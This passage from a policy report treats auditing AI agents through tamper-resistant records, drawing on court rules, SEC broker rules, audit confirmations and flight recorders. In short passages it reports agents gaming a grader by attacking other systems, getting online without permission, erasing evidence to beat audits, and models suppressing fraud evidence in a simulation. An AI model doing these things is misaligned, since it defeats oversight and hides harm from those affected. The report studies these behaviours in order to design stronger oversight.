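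A larger penalty helps as long as some evidence survives. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent would lose an average of 12 points for a hidden violation even at the 4% audit rate, so it would obey. But if the agent could erase all the evidence by spending the same 4 points, it would keep 6 of its 10 points whatever the penalty, even if the developer audited every run. The developer's remaining options are to make erasure take more points than the violation gains, remove ways to conceal the violation, or reduce the gain. Storage that the agent cannot write to does the first or second, and giving credit for stopping does the third.

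Very rare audits with very large penalties have another weakness. If an agent can spend resources to find out whether an audit is coming, it will behave on the days when it expects one. There is therefore a minimum audit rate that no penalty can lower.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents already had the answers to their hacking tasks through unauthorized means. They expected a check on how they had obtained the answers and kept attacking other systems to defeat it, but OpenAI's internal grader did not perform that check. Evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, which met one of the model's three conditions. The other two were not met. The agents expected disqualification at worst, so they could lose only the credit for the task. An honest agent that gave up could expect no credit anyway, because no OpenAI model had ever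 solved most of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. The grader was also fixed in advance, so the agents could benefit from learning about it.

Gans and Holden did not test this theory on working agents. Nordqvist (2026) rightly stresses in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the theory gives no measured failure rate and does not prove that deployed agents will behave as it predicts. It assumes that the agent understands the odds and that the penalty changes its choices.

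Some agents do not respond to penalties. In a simulated society of AI agents, *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found that the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile told it to create conflict, and its reasoning treated being reported as more conflict, not as a deterrent. This is compatible with Gans and Holden's result, because their penalties are part of the agent's objective, while these sanctions left Anchor's instructions unchanged. Still, the simulation suggests that a rule about missing records should target operators, who can lose money and be sued.

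### How US courts treat lost records

When one side in a lawsuit has lost evidence, a court can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence was unfavourable to that side. For electronic records in US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines when a court may do so.

According to the American Association for Justice, a party asking for sanctions over missing records must show that the other side had a duty to preserve them and lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps. The duty applies when a party expects a lawsuit or is already in one. If the loss harms the case of the party asking for sanctions, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", as quoted on the website e-Discovery Team.

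An adverse inference requires more, namely a finding that the side that lost the records meant to keep the other side from using them in the lawsuit. The court must make that finding before it may presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the side that lost them.

Before this version took effect in December 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence was enough to justify an adverse inference from lost evidence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among those that had allowed the inference for negligence in at least some circumstances. The new rule ended that practice for electronic records but did not change the law on physical evidence. In some US courts, a firm that carelessly loses a paper ledger may therefore fare worse than one that carelessly loses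 an electronic log.

Suppose the furniture maker deletes its logs after thirty days and the dispute over the 4 March payment reaches a US federal court.

| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The firm's software deletes the log on 3 April, and Larch Timber first complains on 13 April | no sanction, if the firm had no reason to expect a lawsuit on 3 April |
| Larch Timber threatens to sue on 20 March, and the IT department forgets to switch off the deletion | measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss, but normally no adverse inference |
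| Larch Timber threatens to sue on 20 March, and a manager lets the deletion run so that entry 2 will disappear | an adverse inference, or even judgment against the firm |

Routine deletion is not sanctioned in the first case because no duty to preserve existed yet, and it does not bring the severe sanctions in the second because forgetting does not count as intent. The 2006 version of the rule more explicitly ruled out sanctions, except in exceptional circumstances, for records lost through the "routine, good-faith operation of an electronic information system" (Johnson and Gish, 2018, *Developments in Spoliation Case Law*).

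Judges seem to have applied the 2015 rule as its drafters intended. An early review of cases, Mondaq's *Courts Are Closely Following Amended Rule 37(e)'s Limits on Sanctions*, found that courts were not imposing severe sanctions for negligent loss. Allman (2024) likewise describes adverse inferences as available only for "specific intent". But Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Potential Adverse Inference Instruction for Unintended ESI Spoliation* describes two competing readings of the rule, one of which might let a jury draw the inference even when the loss was unintentional.

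Intent is a poor test for agent records, though it is a sensible one for punishment. The operator sets the deletion period long before any dispute, and proof of a bad motive would usually be in the operator's own files. An agent may also destroy evidence without being told to. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 language models in a simulated company and found that most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect the company's profits, though some firmly resisted. If the invoice agent deleted entry 2 for a similar reason, the furniture maker's staff might not have intended the deletion. The rule predates such agents, and its wording does not settle whether the agent's purpose would count as the firm's.

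### Whether a missing record should count against the operator

A stricter rule would drop the test of intent and count a missing agent record against the operator, whatever the cause. The case for it is that the operator chooses the harness, storage and deletion period, while Larch Timber chooses none of them. The software company TinyFish argues in its newsletter that the consequences of a missing record currently fall entirely on the people affected, not on those who build and run agents.

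Records can go missing through innocent failures, as when SWE-agent dropped tool calls. The more often this happens, the less a verifier can conclude from a missing record.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are improper and that half of those have no record. If honest payments lose their records as often as SWE-agent lost tool calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, about 9% of the time, another 891 payments have no record. Only about 5% of the payments without records are then improper, so presuming guilt would nearly always be wrong. If honest payments lose their records 1% of the time, the share rises to 34%. At 0.1%, it is 83%, and a missing record is quite strong evidence of an improper payment.

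These numbers are invented, but they show that the objection is strongest when logging is unreliable. The operator can make logging more reliable by keeping a second copy elsewhere, so that one failed disk does not destroy both, and it can report an outage as soon as it happens. Losing a whole afternoon of logs looks innocent if the operator announced the loss the same day, unlike losing only the seven seconds in which the agent changed an account number.

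Too many false alarms would also weaken the rule. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, especially when people have to review what the software flags and there are too few reviewers. An auditor who had to investigate all 941 gaps in the first example would have little time for the 50 that mattered.

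The rule is easier to defend if it decides who bears the loss when a record is missing, without accusing anyone of fraud. The correct verdict on the agent's conduct may still be "undecidable", but someone has to bear the loss of 8,400 euros. If the firm cannot produce a record of the phone call it was supposed to make, a court or contract could presume that it never made the call unless it proves otherwise, perhaps with the telephone company's records. That presumption covers only what the missing record should have shown. A finding that the firm destroyed the record on purpose would still need evidence of intent.

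However, the penalty for a missing record has to be large enough to deter the firm from losing it. If a record would cost the firm 8,400 euros and its absence costs 2,000, the firm gains by losing it. Gans and Holden found this flaw in a penalty limited to disqualification. Penalizing a missing record as heavily as the worst thing it could show would remove the incentive, but it would be harsh on an honest firm whose only copy failed. This penalty is much fairer when an independent copy exists, because innocent failures rarely destroy both copies.

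An operator could still avoid gaps by recording less. Numbering entries exposes deletions only among the events a firm logs, so a firm that never logs changes of account will show no gap where they occurred. Counting missing records against operators would therefore reward poor logging unless someone else specified in advance which events they must record.

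## How finance keeps records out of the audited firm's control

US firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves are called broker-dealers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, decides which records they must make, so they cannot hide a bad trade by choosing not to record it. Every day they must list each purchase and sale, each delivery of securities and each movement of cash. The firms write these records and usually store them, but another regulation, Rule 17a-4, prohibits them from deleting the records early or withholding them from a regulator.

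Auditors treat a company's cash more strictly. They ask the bank how much there is, because the company's own records might be false.

### How long brokers keep records

Rule 17a-4 sets a minimum period for each type of record. The current text in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, includes these:

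| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| daily lists of trades and cash movements | six years |
| messages about the firm's business, including internal memos | three years |
| terms on which a customer opened an account | six years after the account closes |
| reports that look for unusual activity in customers' accounts | eighteen months |
| minute books and articles of incorporation | as long as the firm exists |

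A rule like this would work for the invoice agent with little change. If the furniture maker had to keep its payment log for three years, Larch Timber could complain after forty days and the log would still exist. The firm could also limit the cost by keeping payments, approvals and changes of account for years, and the text of routine emails for a few months.

The reports on unusual activity are the records in the table most like an agent's monitor alerts, but the comparison is weaker here. A broker need not keep these reports if it can promptly reproduce them on request. That makes sense for a program that flags every withdrawal above a fixed sum, because it will flag the same withdrawals next year. But a monitor built on a language model may give a different result for the same payment the second time, or its developer may have withdrawn the model. The furniture maker should therefore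 keep the original alerts.

### What brokers gained from the audit-trail option

From 1997, a broker that kept its records electronically had to store them in write-once form. The SEC amended this rule in October 2022, and since January 2023 a broker may instead use a system with an audit trail, which allows changes but must record every modification and deletion, the time of each, and the identity of any individual responsible. The system must also be able to re-create the original record. If the furniture maker's supplier database worked this way, it would still hold the account number ending 2218 after the agent replaced it with 7730.

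The SEC made the change mostly for practical reasons. When it adopted the amendments, it explained that many brokers ran a write-once system only for compliance (SEC, 2022). They normally answered regulators' requests from their everyday systems, which held the same information and were easier to search. The regulators' staff rarely asked for the write-once copy unless they suspected that someone had altered a record.

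A verifier most needs a separate copy when it suspects alteration, but a broker that relies on an audit trail no longer has to keep one in write-once form. The SEC maintains that the audit trail gives the same level of protection because examiners can test whether the system re-creates an original. That test would reveal a system that loses old versions, but not necessarily tampering by an administrator who can edit both the record and its trail. The rule does not require an outside witness, so this risk depends on how well the broker restricts its own administrators.

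In 2017, a group of trade associations petitioned the SEC to require only "appropriate systems and controls", as the regulator of US futures markets already did. The SEC refused, saying that this would describe how a firm should design its system without setting a result that anyone could test. Anyone who writes rules for agents will face the same choice. "The firm must be able to show Larch Timber's account details as they stood at 09:21 on 4 March" is a much better requirement than "the firm must keep appropriate logs".

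The audit-trail rule would need to change for an agent. One commenter told the SEC that the "actor" behind a change is often an automated process. The final rule covers automated changes but requires an identity only when an individual made the change. The furniture maker's trail should also name the agent and its version, so that an auditor can tell the agent's changes from those of other software.

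The audit trail also covers only the final records that the SEC requires, not drafts or intermediate versions. For example, a broker's system may update its list of trades all day, but the trail has to cover only the finished daily list. That works for brokers because the finished list must include every trade. If a similar rule required the furniture maker to keep a daily list of suppliers' bank accounts, the agent could switch Larch Timber's account to 7730 in the morning, make the payment and switch it back before evening. The day's list would show only 2218. A rule for agents should therefore treat each change as a separate record.

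### Who opens the archive if the broker refuses

Under Rule 17a-4, a broker must promptly give the SEC any record it requests, with the audit trail if there is one. In case the broker fails to do so, somebody else with access to the archive must have signed an undertaking to download the records for regulators, filed in advance with the body that examines the broker. The regulator gives the broker reasonable notice before turning to the person who signed.

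Before the amendments, this person had to be an outsider. The SEC originally proposed to replace the outsider with a senior officer of the firm, because commenters had called the requirement outdated and warned that giving outsiders access exposed client data to leaks and attacks. The security company NCC Group objected, arguing that an independent route to the records gives brokers a clear incentive to cooperate. 17a-4, LLC, which acts as the outsider for brokers and so had business to lose, also objected. The SEC decided to let brokers choose either an unaffiliated third party or an executive officer. The executive may appoint up to two other officers as stand-ins and up to three specialists to help, but remains responsible for the undertaking.

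The two options protect against different failures. An executive with the right passwords can help if the IT department is slow or disorganised. If management has decided to withhold a record, however, the executive is part of that management. Naming an executive does give the regulator a particular person to hold responsible. But brokers decide which option to use, and those that choose the executive give up the only part of the arrangement that worked without the firm's cooperation.

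A traditional record-keeping company must promise that the SEC may examine a broker's records and receive complete copies. Cloud companies objected that they could not promise this because their customers often encrypt the files. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, explains that a cloud company may now promise instead to help regulators "within its ability" and not to obstruct them. This option is available only if the broker can reach the records without the cloud company's help. If only the broker can decrypt the files, the cloud company can preserve them but cannot show a regulator what they contain.

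The furniture maker could copy the stronger version of this arrangement by having its archive company sign a promise to release the March log to a named verifier if the firm did not do so within, say, ten days. Choosing the verifier is harder. Rule 17a-4 gives access to the SEC, state securities regulators and the industry's self-regulatory bodies, all of which have staff to examine brokers. It gives a broker's customers no right to open the archive, and Larch Timber would be in the same position as those customers.

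### The auditor writes to the bank

These rules don't ensure that the broker's entries are true. A false entry can sit in write-once storage for six years, and the outsider with the password would download it unchanged. Auditors of companies listed in the United States therefore have to obtain evidence about cash from outside the company, through a procedure called confirmation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, sets the current rules for confirmation in *AS 2310* (2023).

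1. The auditor, not the company, selects the balances or transactions to check.
2. The auditor identifies an outsider who knows the answer, such as the company's bank, and makes sure that the request has the right address.
3. The auditor sends the request directly to the bank.
4. The bank replies directly to the auditor. If it replies to the company instead, the auditor asks it to send the answer again, and if no direct answer comes, treats the request as unanswered.
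5. The auditor looks for signs that someone intercepted the exchange, such as a reply from an unexpected address or one without a signature.
6. If the answer differs from the company's books, the auditor investigates. If there is no reliable answer, the auditor needs other evidence.

For cash, the auditor may also skip the letter and look at the balance directly in the bank's own system.

The wording of an auditor's request affects how reliable the answer is. The request can state the balance in the company's books and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that a blank form may give more reliable evidence, although fewer people reply because it takes more effort. A third type asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. No reply could mean that the recipient agrees or that they never opened the letter, so these requests are not sufficient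 evidence on their own under the PCAOB's standard.

Auditors have not always followed such rules. The PCAOB revised its earlier standard partly because its inspectors kept finding problems with confirmations, and some auditors had faced enforcement action for failures such as losing control of the confirmation process (Federal Register, 2023).

Confirmation would work well on the 4 March payment. Suppose the furniture maker's auditor asks the bank where the 8,400 euros went, and asks Larch Timber which account it uses and how much it is owed. The bank gives an account ending in 7730. Larch Timber gives one ending in 2218 and adds that nobody has paid invoice 4471. The auditor has found the misdirected payment without opening the agent's log. (The auditor should not take Larch Timber's address from the supplier database, since a thief who changed the account number may have changed the email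 address too.)

The main drawback is that auditors check a sample, often months later, and might never select a payment of 8,400 euros.

### Wirecard and the missing 1.9 billion euros

Wirecard was a German payments company that claimed to have large sums in trust accounts in Asia. In June 2020, the Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 its auditor, EY, had not directly asked OCBC Bank in Singapore whether it held the money. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee who supposedly looked after the accounts.

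By the time EY audited Wirecard's 2019 accounts, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks told EY that the documents showing the balances were false. On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm 1.9 billion euros of cash, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Four days later, Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

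AS 2310 did not govern this audit, but the international standard on confirmations already required auditors to keep control of the requests. EY argued that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving many parties, and that even a very thorough audit may fail to uncover collusion on that scale. This argument has some merit, because a letter that appears to come from a bank is not always genuine. BDO Unibank, one of the Philippine banks, said a rogue employee had falsified a document. But the argument explains less about 2016 to 2018, when by the Financial Times's account EY did not ask OCBC at all. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its duties in the audits for those years. It fined EY 500,000 euros and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as banks and listed firms.

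The trustee is the most relevant part of the case for agents because it was formally a separate party and its letters looked like outside evidence. Singapore prosecutors later charged its director with falsifying letters that confirmed the balances. The PCAOB's standard addresses this risk in two places. An auditor who knows of a reason to doubt an outsider's objectivity must consider it when choosing whom to ask. And if an intermediary passes requests and answers between the auditor and the bank, the auditor must find out whether the audited firm could override the intermediary's controls, for instance through ownership or a contract. If the firm could, the auditor may not use that intermediary.

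The second test would suit the software platforms and archive companies that store agents' logs. If the furniture maker's contract lets it instruct an archive to replace a file, the archive's copy is no more trustworthy than the furniture maker's own.

### Actions that no bank sees

Confirmation needs an outsider who took part in the event or saw it. The morning of 4 March included several events, and only some of them had such an outsider:

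| Event | Who outside the firm could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Larch Timber sends invoice 4471 | Larch Timber |
| The forged email arrives | perhaps the firm's email provider |
| The agent changes the account number | nobody, if the firm runs its own supplier database |
| Nobody telephones Larch Timber | Larch Timber, and perhaps the telephone company |
| A. Moreau approves the payment | nobody; Moreau works for the firm |
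| The bank pays the account ending 7730 | the bank |

The change of account is the most important event, and an auditor has nobody to ask about it. The auditor could infer from the other answers that the account was changed, but not whether the agent, Moreau or somebody else changed it. There is also nobody to ask about most of what an agent does inside a company, such as reading the payroll, editing a file or rejecting a safer plan. The model's developer may have a copy of the agent's requests, but it is less impartial than a bank.

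A firm can sometimes create an outside record of an internal action. For example, the furniture maker could let its bank keep the list of approved supplier accounts. The agent would have to ask the bank before paying a new account, and the bank would record the request. The extra step is worth the inconvenience for changes that could send money to a thief. Requiring a similar step for every file the agent opens would be impractical, so finance is not a complete model for recording internal actions.

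### Messages that brokers never recorded

Brokers have also shown how a strict storage rule can fail. Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep messages about their business, but for years many of their employees discussed business by personal text and on apps such as WhatsApp. According to Insurance Journal (2024), firms in one group of cases admitted that these messages included investment recommendations and advice. Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications* reports that the employees at fault included supervisors and senior managers, and that the failures deprived the SEC of such messages in its investigations.

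The messages never reached the storage system, so better storage would not have helped. The rule requires a broker's system to check automatically that it stores records completely and accurately. But the SEC designed that check for records added to the system, and the check cannot detect a text message on a trader's own phone.

According to SEC figures reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency brought 95 actions over unrecorded messages from fiscal year 2022 onwards and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per action. The total for all US regulators is higher. In one round of cases, Legal Dive reports, 11 companies owed the SEC $289 million, and fines from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, brought the total to $549 million.

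The campaign may be over. In January 2025, shortly before the US administration changed, the SEC charged another 12 firms, and White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* suggested that these might be the last. The SEC's new leadership has since disowned the cases, arguing in a statement on CLS Blue Sky Blog that they identified no direct harm to investors and rested on a misreading of securities law.

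The point about harm has some force, since many of the messages were probably trivial and $2.3 billion is a lot of money, but it is hard to identify the harm in a message that nobody kept. The cases also show that a recording duty achieves little by itself. These firms had compliance departments and knew the rule, but their staff still used unrecorded channels, which suggests that the staff thought they were unlikely to be caught.

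An operator has more control over an agent than a bank has over a trader with a private phone. The operator can let the agent reach the internet only through a program that records the traffic, although OpenAI's agents managed to get online without permission. The people around the agent also have private phones. If a manager at the furniture maker texts Moreau "approve Larch, no need to call them", no harness would record that message, even though it would explain the missing phone call better than anything in the agent's log.

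### The crime of destroying records

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about its work for the company. The earlier law punished people who persuaded others to shred documents but not those who did the shredding themselves, as the Supreme Court noted in *Yates v. United States* (2015). Under the Act, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, hides or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to twenty years.

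The offence covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" an investigation, so it can apply before any investigation begins. It also covers false entries. If someone at the furniture maker expected a federal fraud inquiry and logged a phone call that never took place, that could be as serious as deleting entry 2. The offence would not cover a private dispute with Larch Timber over an unpaid invoice, because it applies only to matters that fall to a federal agency or a bankruptcy court.

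The Act also gives auditors some custody of the evidence. They must keep the working papers from their audits of listed companies for five years, which an SEC rule extends to seven. A bank's answer to a confirmation request therefore survives in the auditor's files even if the company deletes its own records. Any part of an agent's log that the auditor copied would survive in the same way. This safeguard is useful and needs no new technology, but it protects only the records that the auditor looked at, and only from the day they were copied.

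The criminal offence is harder to apply to an agent because it depends on a person's knowledge and intent. An employee who tells the invoice agent to delete entry 2 before investigators arrive has plainly used it as a tool. But if the agent deleted the entry on its own initiative, much as most models in Rivasseau's simulation suppressed evidence, there might be no guilty employee. The threat of prison would not deter the agent, so the furniture maker would have to rely on denying it permission to delete its log.

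## Who takes custody of aircraft flight recorders

A US broker keeps its own records, although regulators may demand to see them. An airline owns its flight recorders, but after a serious accident it must hand them over to government investigators, who decide when and how to read them.

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and background noise, from which investigators can estimate engine speed.

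### What the crew can change

Regulators decide what the recorders must capture, so an airline, like a broker, cannot hide a mistake by choosing not to record it. On US airliners built after August 2002, the data recorder must capture 88 measurements.

The voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and stops when it powers down, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest sound with the newest.

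Pilots cannot edit the recording, but they can stop it by pulling a circuit breaker. A US federal rule also permits recorders that can erase anything more than 15 minutes old. In December 1997, both recorders on SilkAir flight 185 stopped, one after the other, before the aircraft dived into a river in Indonesia and killed all 104 people on board. The recordings made before then survived. US investigators thought a pilot had probably acted deliberately, while the Indonesian authorities could not determine the cause.

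### How investigators take custody

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), custody passes to it in these steps:

1. The operator immediately notifies the NTSB of an accident or of certain serious incidents, such as landing on the wrong runway.
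2. The operator preserves the recorders, the wreckage and all records about the flight, the crew and the aircraft's maintenance until the NTSB takes custody or releases them.
3. The NTSB may enter the site, copy any relevant record, demand evidence by subpoena and take possession of whatever it needs.
4. The NTSB alone decides when and how to test the evidence and extract data.
5. The NTSB returns the recorders when it no longer needs them.

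The second step also covers what people write after the event. eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires the operator to keep its internal documents and memos about the event until the NTSB says otherwise. A similar duty would forbid the furniture maker from deleting the emails in which its managers discussed Larch Timber's complaint. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of an aircraft after an accident can go to prison for up to ten years.

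Other countries follow Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigations published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), the country where the accident happened must protect the evidence and keep it in safe custody, and its investigators must be independent of the aviation authorities and anyone else who could interfere. The investigating country must also have the recorders read without delay, according to ICAO training slides.

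Not every country has a laboratory that can read flight recorders, so guidance from Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, calls for early arrangements with another country. It also recommends that representatives of the countries where the manufacturer and the airline are based attend the reading. Their presence would make it harder for the investigating country to misreport what was on the recorder.

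### How companies take part in an investigation

The NTSB investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year with about 400 employees, who also cover railways, roads, shipping and pipelines. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency gets technical help by appointing airlines, manufacturers and other organisations as "parties" to an investigation.

A party to an NTSB investigation works under the NTSB's direction. It may not send lawyers, and its representatives sign a form stating that they are not there to prepare for litigation. If a party reviews its own conduct, it must give the NTSB the findings, and it can lose its party status for withholding information. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but do not take part in the analysis or write the final report. They may submit their own proposed findings, which the NTSB publishes.

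This reverses the arrangement in which OpenAI set the terms for METR and Redwood. The company still contributes its expertise but cannot choose the scope or edit the conclusions.

The arrangement still gives the companies an advantage. Their staff help establish facts that the companies' liability may later depend on, while people harmed by the accident normally have no such role. The NTSB appoints as parties only organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can offer expertise. Under the same rules, the furniture maker could be a party to an investigation of its agent, but Larch Timber probably could not.

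### Limits on the use of cockpit audio

Pilots have good reason to dislike being recorded all day at work. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, holds in *Use of Flight Recorders* that nobody should use the recordings except to investigate accidents and incidents. US law partly imposes this restriction.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* (2019) bars the NTSB from publishing any cockpit audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. The NTSB publishes them at the public hearing or, if there is no hearing, when it releases most of the other factual reports. The airline cannot cite the pilots' privacy to withhold an embarrassing passage, because the investigators decide what is relevant and the law sets when they release it.

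In a lawsuit, a judge may give one side the unpublished audio only after reviewing it privately and finding that a fair trial requires it, and must then restrict who can receive it. The U.S. Code also bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. This fits the aim of accident investigations, which under Annex 13 is solely prevention and not apportioning blame, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022).

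The FAA may not use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. But once an airline gets its recorder back, the FAA has no control over what the airline does with the audio. When the FAA proposed longer recordings, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some feared that employers would misinterpret conversations and that pilots would censor themselves, which could cause accidents. The FAA decided that the benefit to investigations outweighed these concerns, and told pilots to raise any remaining ones with the airlines.

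The ban on publishing audio has become harder to enforce. In 2026, the NTSB published spectrograms, images of the frequencies in a sound, from the cockpit recording of UPS flight 2976, which had crashed in Louisville the previous November. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that a man with no knowledge of audio used AI to turn the images back into sound in about ten minutes. Other people posted their reconstructions online. The NTSB temporarily closed its public files on all its investigations, and 41 were still under review at the end of May. Anyone who publishes a partly hidden agent log should expect readers to try to reconstruct the hidden parts.

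### Routine flight data

Airlines also collect flight data for their own use. Many aircraft carry a quick access recorder, which stores much the same data as the flight data recorder but is easier to download from. Airlines use it to look for patterns, such as too many fast landings at one airport. According to the NTSB, the FAA does not require this device or set standards for its crash protection.

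These programmes rely on the FAA's agreement not to use data from approved programmes to punish an airline or its staff, except for crimes or deliberate acts. This gives airlines less reason to avoid collecting unwelcome data. The airline still controls its programme, so the programme resembles a company's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

An airline's own data can still help after an accident. When a panel blew off the side of an aircraft in January 2024, the aircraft's quick access recorder held data from nine flights. The NTSB used the data to work out how normal vibration had gradually moved the panel upwards on earlier flights. An AI agent's operator should likewise keep the agent's everyday logs for its own purposes, but should have to hand them over after an incident.

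### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, when it lost a panel that filled an unused door opening. The pilots landed safely, but eight people had minor injuries.

The voice recorder worked, but its two-hour memory held nothing from the flight. The oldest surviving sound dated from about 80 minutes after the panel came off. Under the airline's manual, the pilots should have pulled the recorder's circuit breaker once the aircraft was secure, but they did not, and the recording had been overwritten by the time maintenance staff came to do it. The NTSB therefore could not determine why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other over the intercom, or whether to recommend new equipment, procedures or training.

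The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio. In 2002, it asked the FAA to require airlines to switch off the recorder after a serious event, but the FAA issued advice instead. The NTSB asked for a requirement again after the Alaska accident. The FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), issued in July, recommends that airlines include an instruction in their manuals for staff to pull the circuit breaker. Airlines do not have to follow this recommendation, and Alaska Airlines already had such an instruction when it lost the audio.

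The airline has since made its dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as its pilots, responsible for preserving recordings. The NTSB thinks this would probably have saved the recording. It is better than relying only on two pilots who have just had an emergency, but it still depends on someone remembering to preserve the recording.

Another record was missing because nobody at Boeing's factory had written it. Workers there had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and somebody closed it without replacing the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's rules required a record of the opening, and that record would have prompted an inspection after the panel was closed. Nobody the investigators questioned said they knew who had opened the panel.

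The NTSB worked out what had happened from photographs, work messages and the bolt holes, which had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the panel tore away. An agent's actions rarely leave physical evidence like this, so an investigator would depend on a record kept by a second writer.

### The move from two hours to 25

In July 2017, an Air Canada aircraft nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where other aircraft were waiting. Its voice recorder overwrote the audio before airline officials learned how serious the event was. In 2018, the NTSB recommended recorders that hold 25 hours of audio, which ICAO and the European Union required on new large aircraft from January 2021.

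The United States took longer. Congress passed a law in May 2024, and the FAA issued its rule in February 2026. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026) fixed only typographical, grammatical and formatting errors. The deadlines now stand as follows, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*:

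| Aircraft | When the 25-hour requirement applies |
|---|---|
| new airliners | if built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| other new aircraft of at least 27,000 kg, with up to 29 seats | if built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| lighter new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | if built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| existing airliners | by 16 May 2030 |

An older US airliner may therefore keep its two-hour recorder for more than three years. The FAA estimated that replacing the voice recorders on all 23,273 existing aircraft that have them would cost about $582 million for the equipment alone. But the longer recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft.

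Logs cost far less to keep. A million sealed entries of the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured take up about half a gigabyte, so the furniture maker would save almost no money by deleting its payment log after thirty days.

### When custody or recording fails

On 8 January 2020, Iran's armed forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Under Annex 13, Iran had custody of the recorders because the crash happened there. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, began downloading their data for Iran on 20 July, more than six months after the crash.

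The pandemic explains only part of the delay, because Iran had already held the recorders for about two months when most countries restricted travel in March. ICAO's *Delay in read out* warned that travel limits and quarantine could delay the delivery of recorders, and suggested handing them over at the airport.

Annex 13 gave custody to a government whose own forces had caused the crash, and ICAO had no power to seize the recorders. An outside custodian for agents' records could have the same conflict of interest if a government both ran the agent and controlled the custodian. The records would then need a custodian the government could not direct, perhaps one in another country.

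Even prompt custody cannot recover data that was never recorded, as the crash of Jeju Air flight 2216 showed. On 29 December 2024, the Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. South Korea sent the damaged data recorder to the NTSB's laboratory within days, but its transport ministry announced in January that both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact. They had apparently lost power.

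The FAA notes that the latest voice recorders include a battery so they can keep recording if the aircraft's electrical system fails. A logging service on another machine would do the same for an agent, because it would keep running if the agent's machine failed.

### Which aviation rules would work for agents

A fixed list of what to record would work well. It should name kinds of action, such as changing payment details, because agents get new tools much more often than aircraft get new controls.

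Records should be preserved automatically. The overwritten recording from the Alaska flight shows that an instruction in a manual is not enough. If Larch Timber threatens to sue, the firm's software could suspend deletion at once, without relying on the IT department to remember.

Transferring custody after an incident would also help, but an agent's misconduct may not be as obvious as a crash. Aviation already has trouble with less visible events. Three of the 22 cases on the NTSB's list involved late notification. A 25-hour recorder would not have helped Larch Timber, which complained after forty days, so logs have to last longer than people usually take to notice harm. Operators would also need a list of events to report, such as a payment to a disputed account or an agent's unauthorised access to the internet. The bank, the supplier or another victim should also be able to have the logs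 preserved, since the operator may not notice the event or may prefer not to report it.

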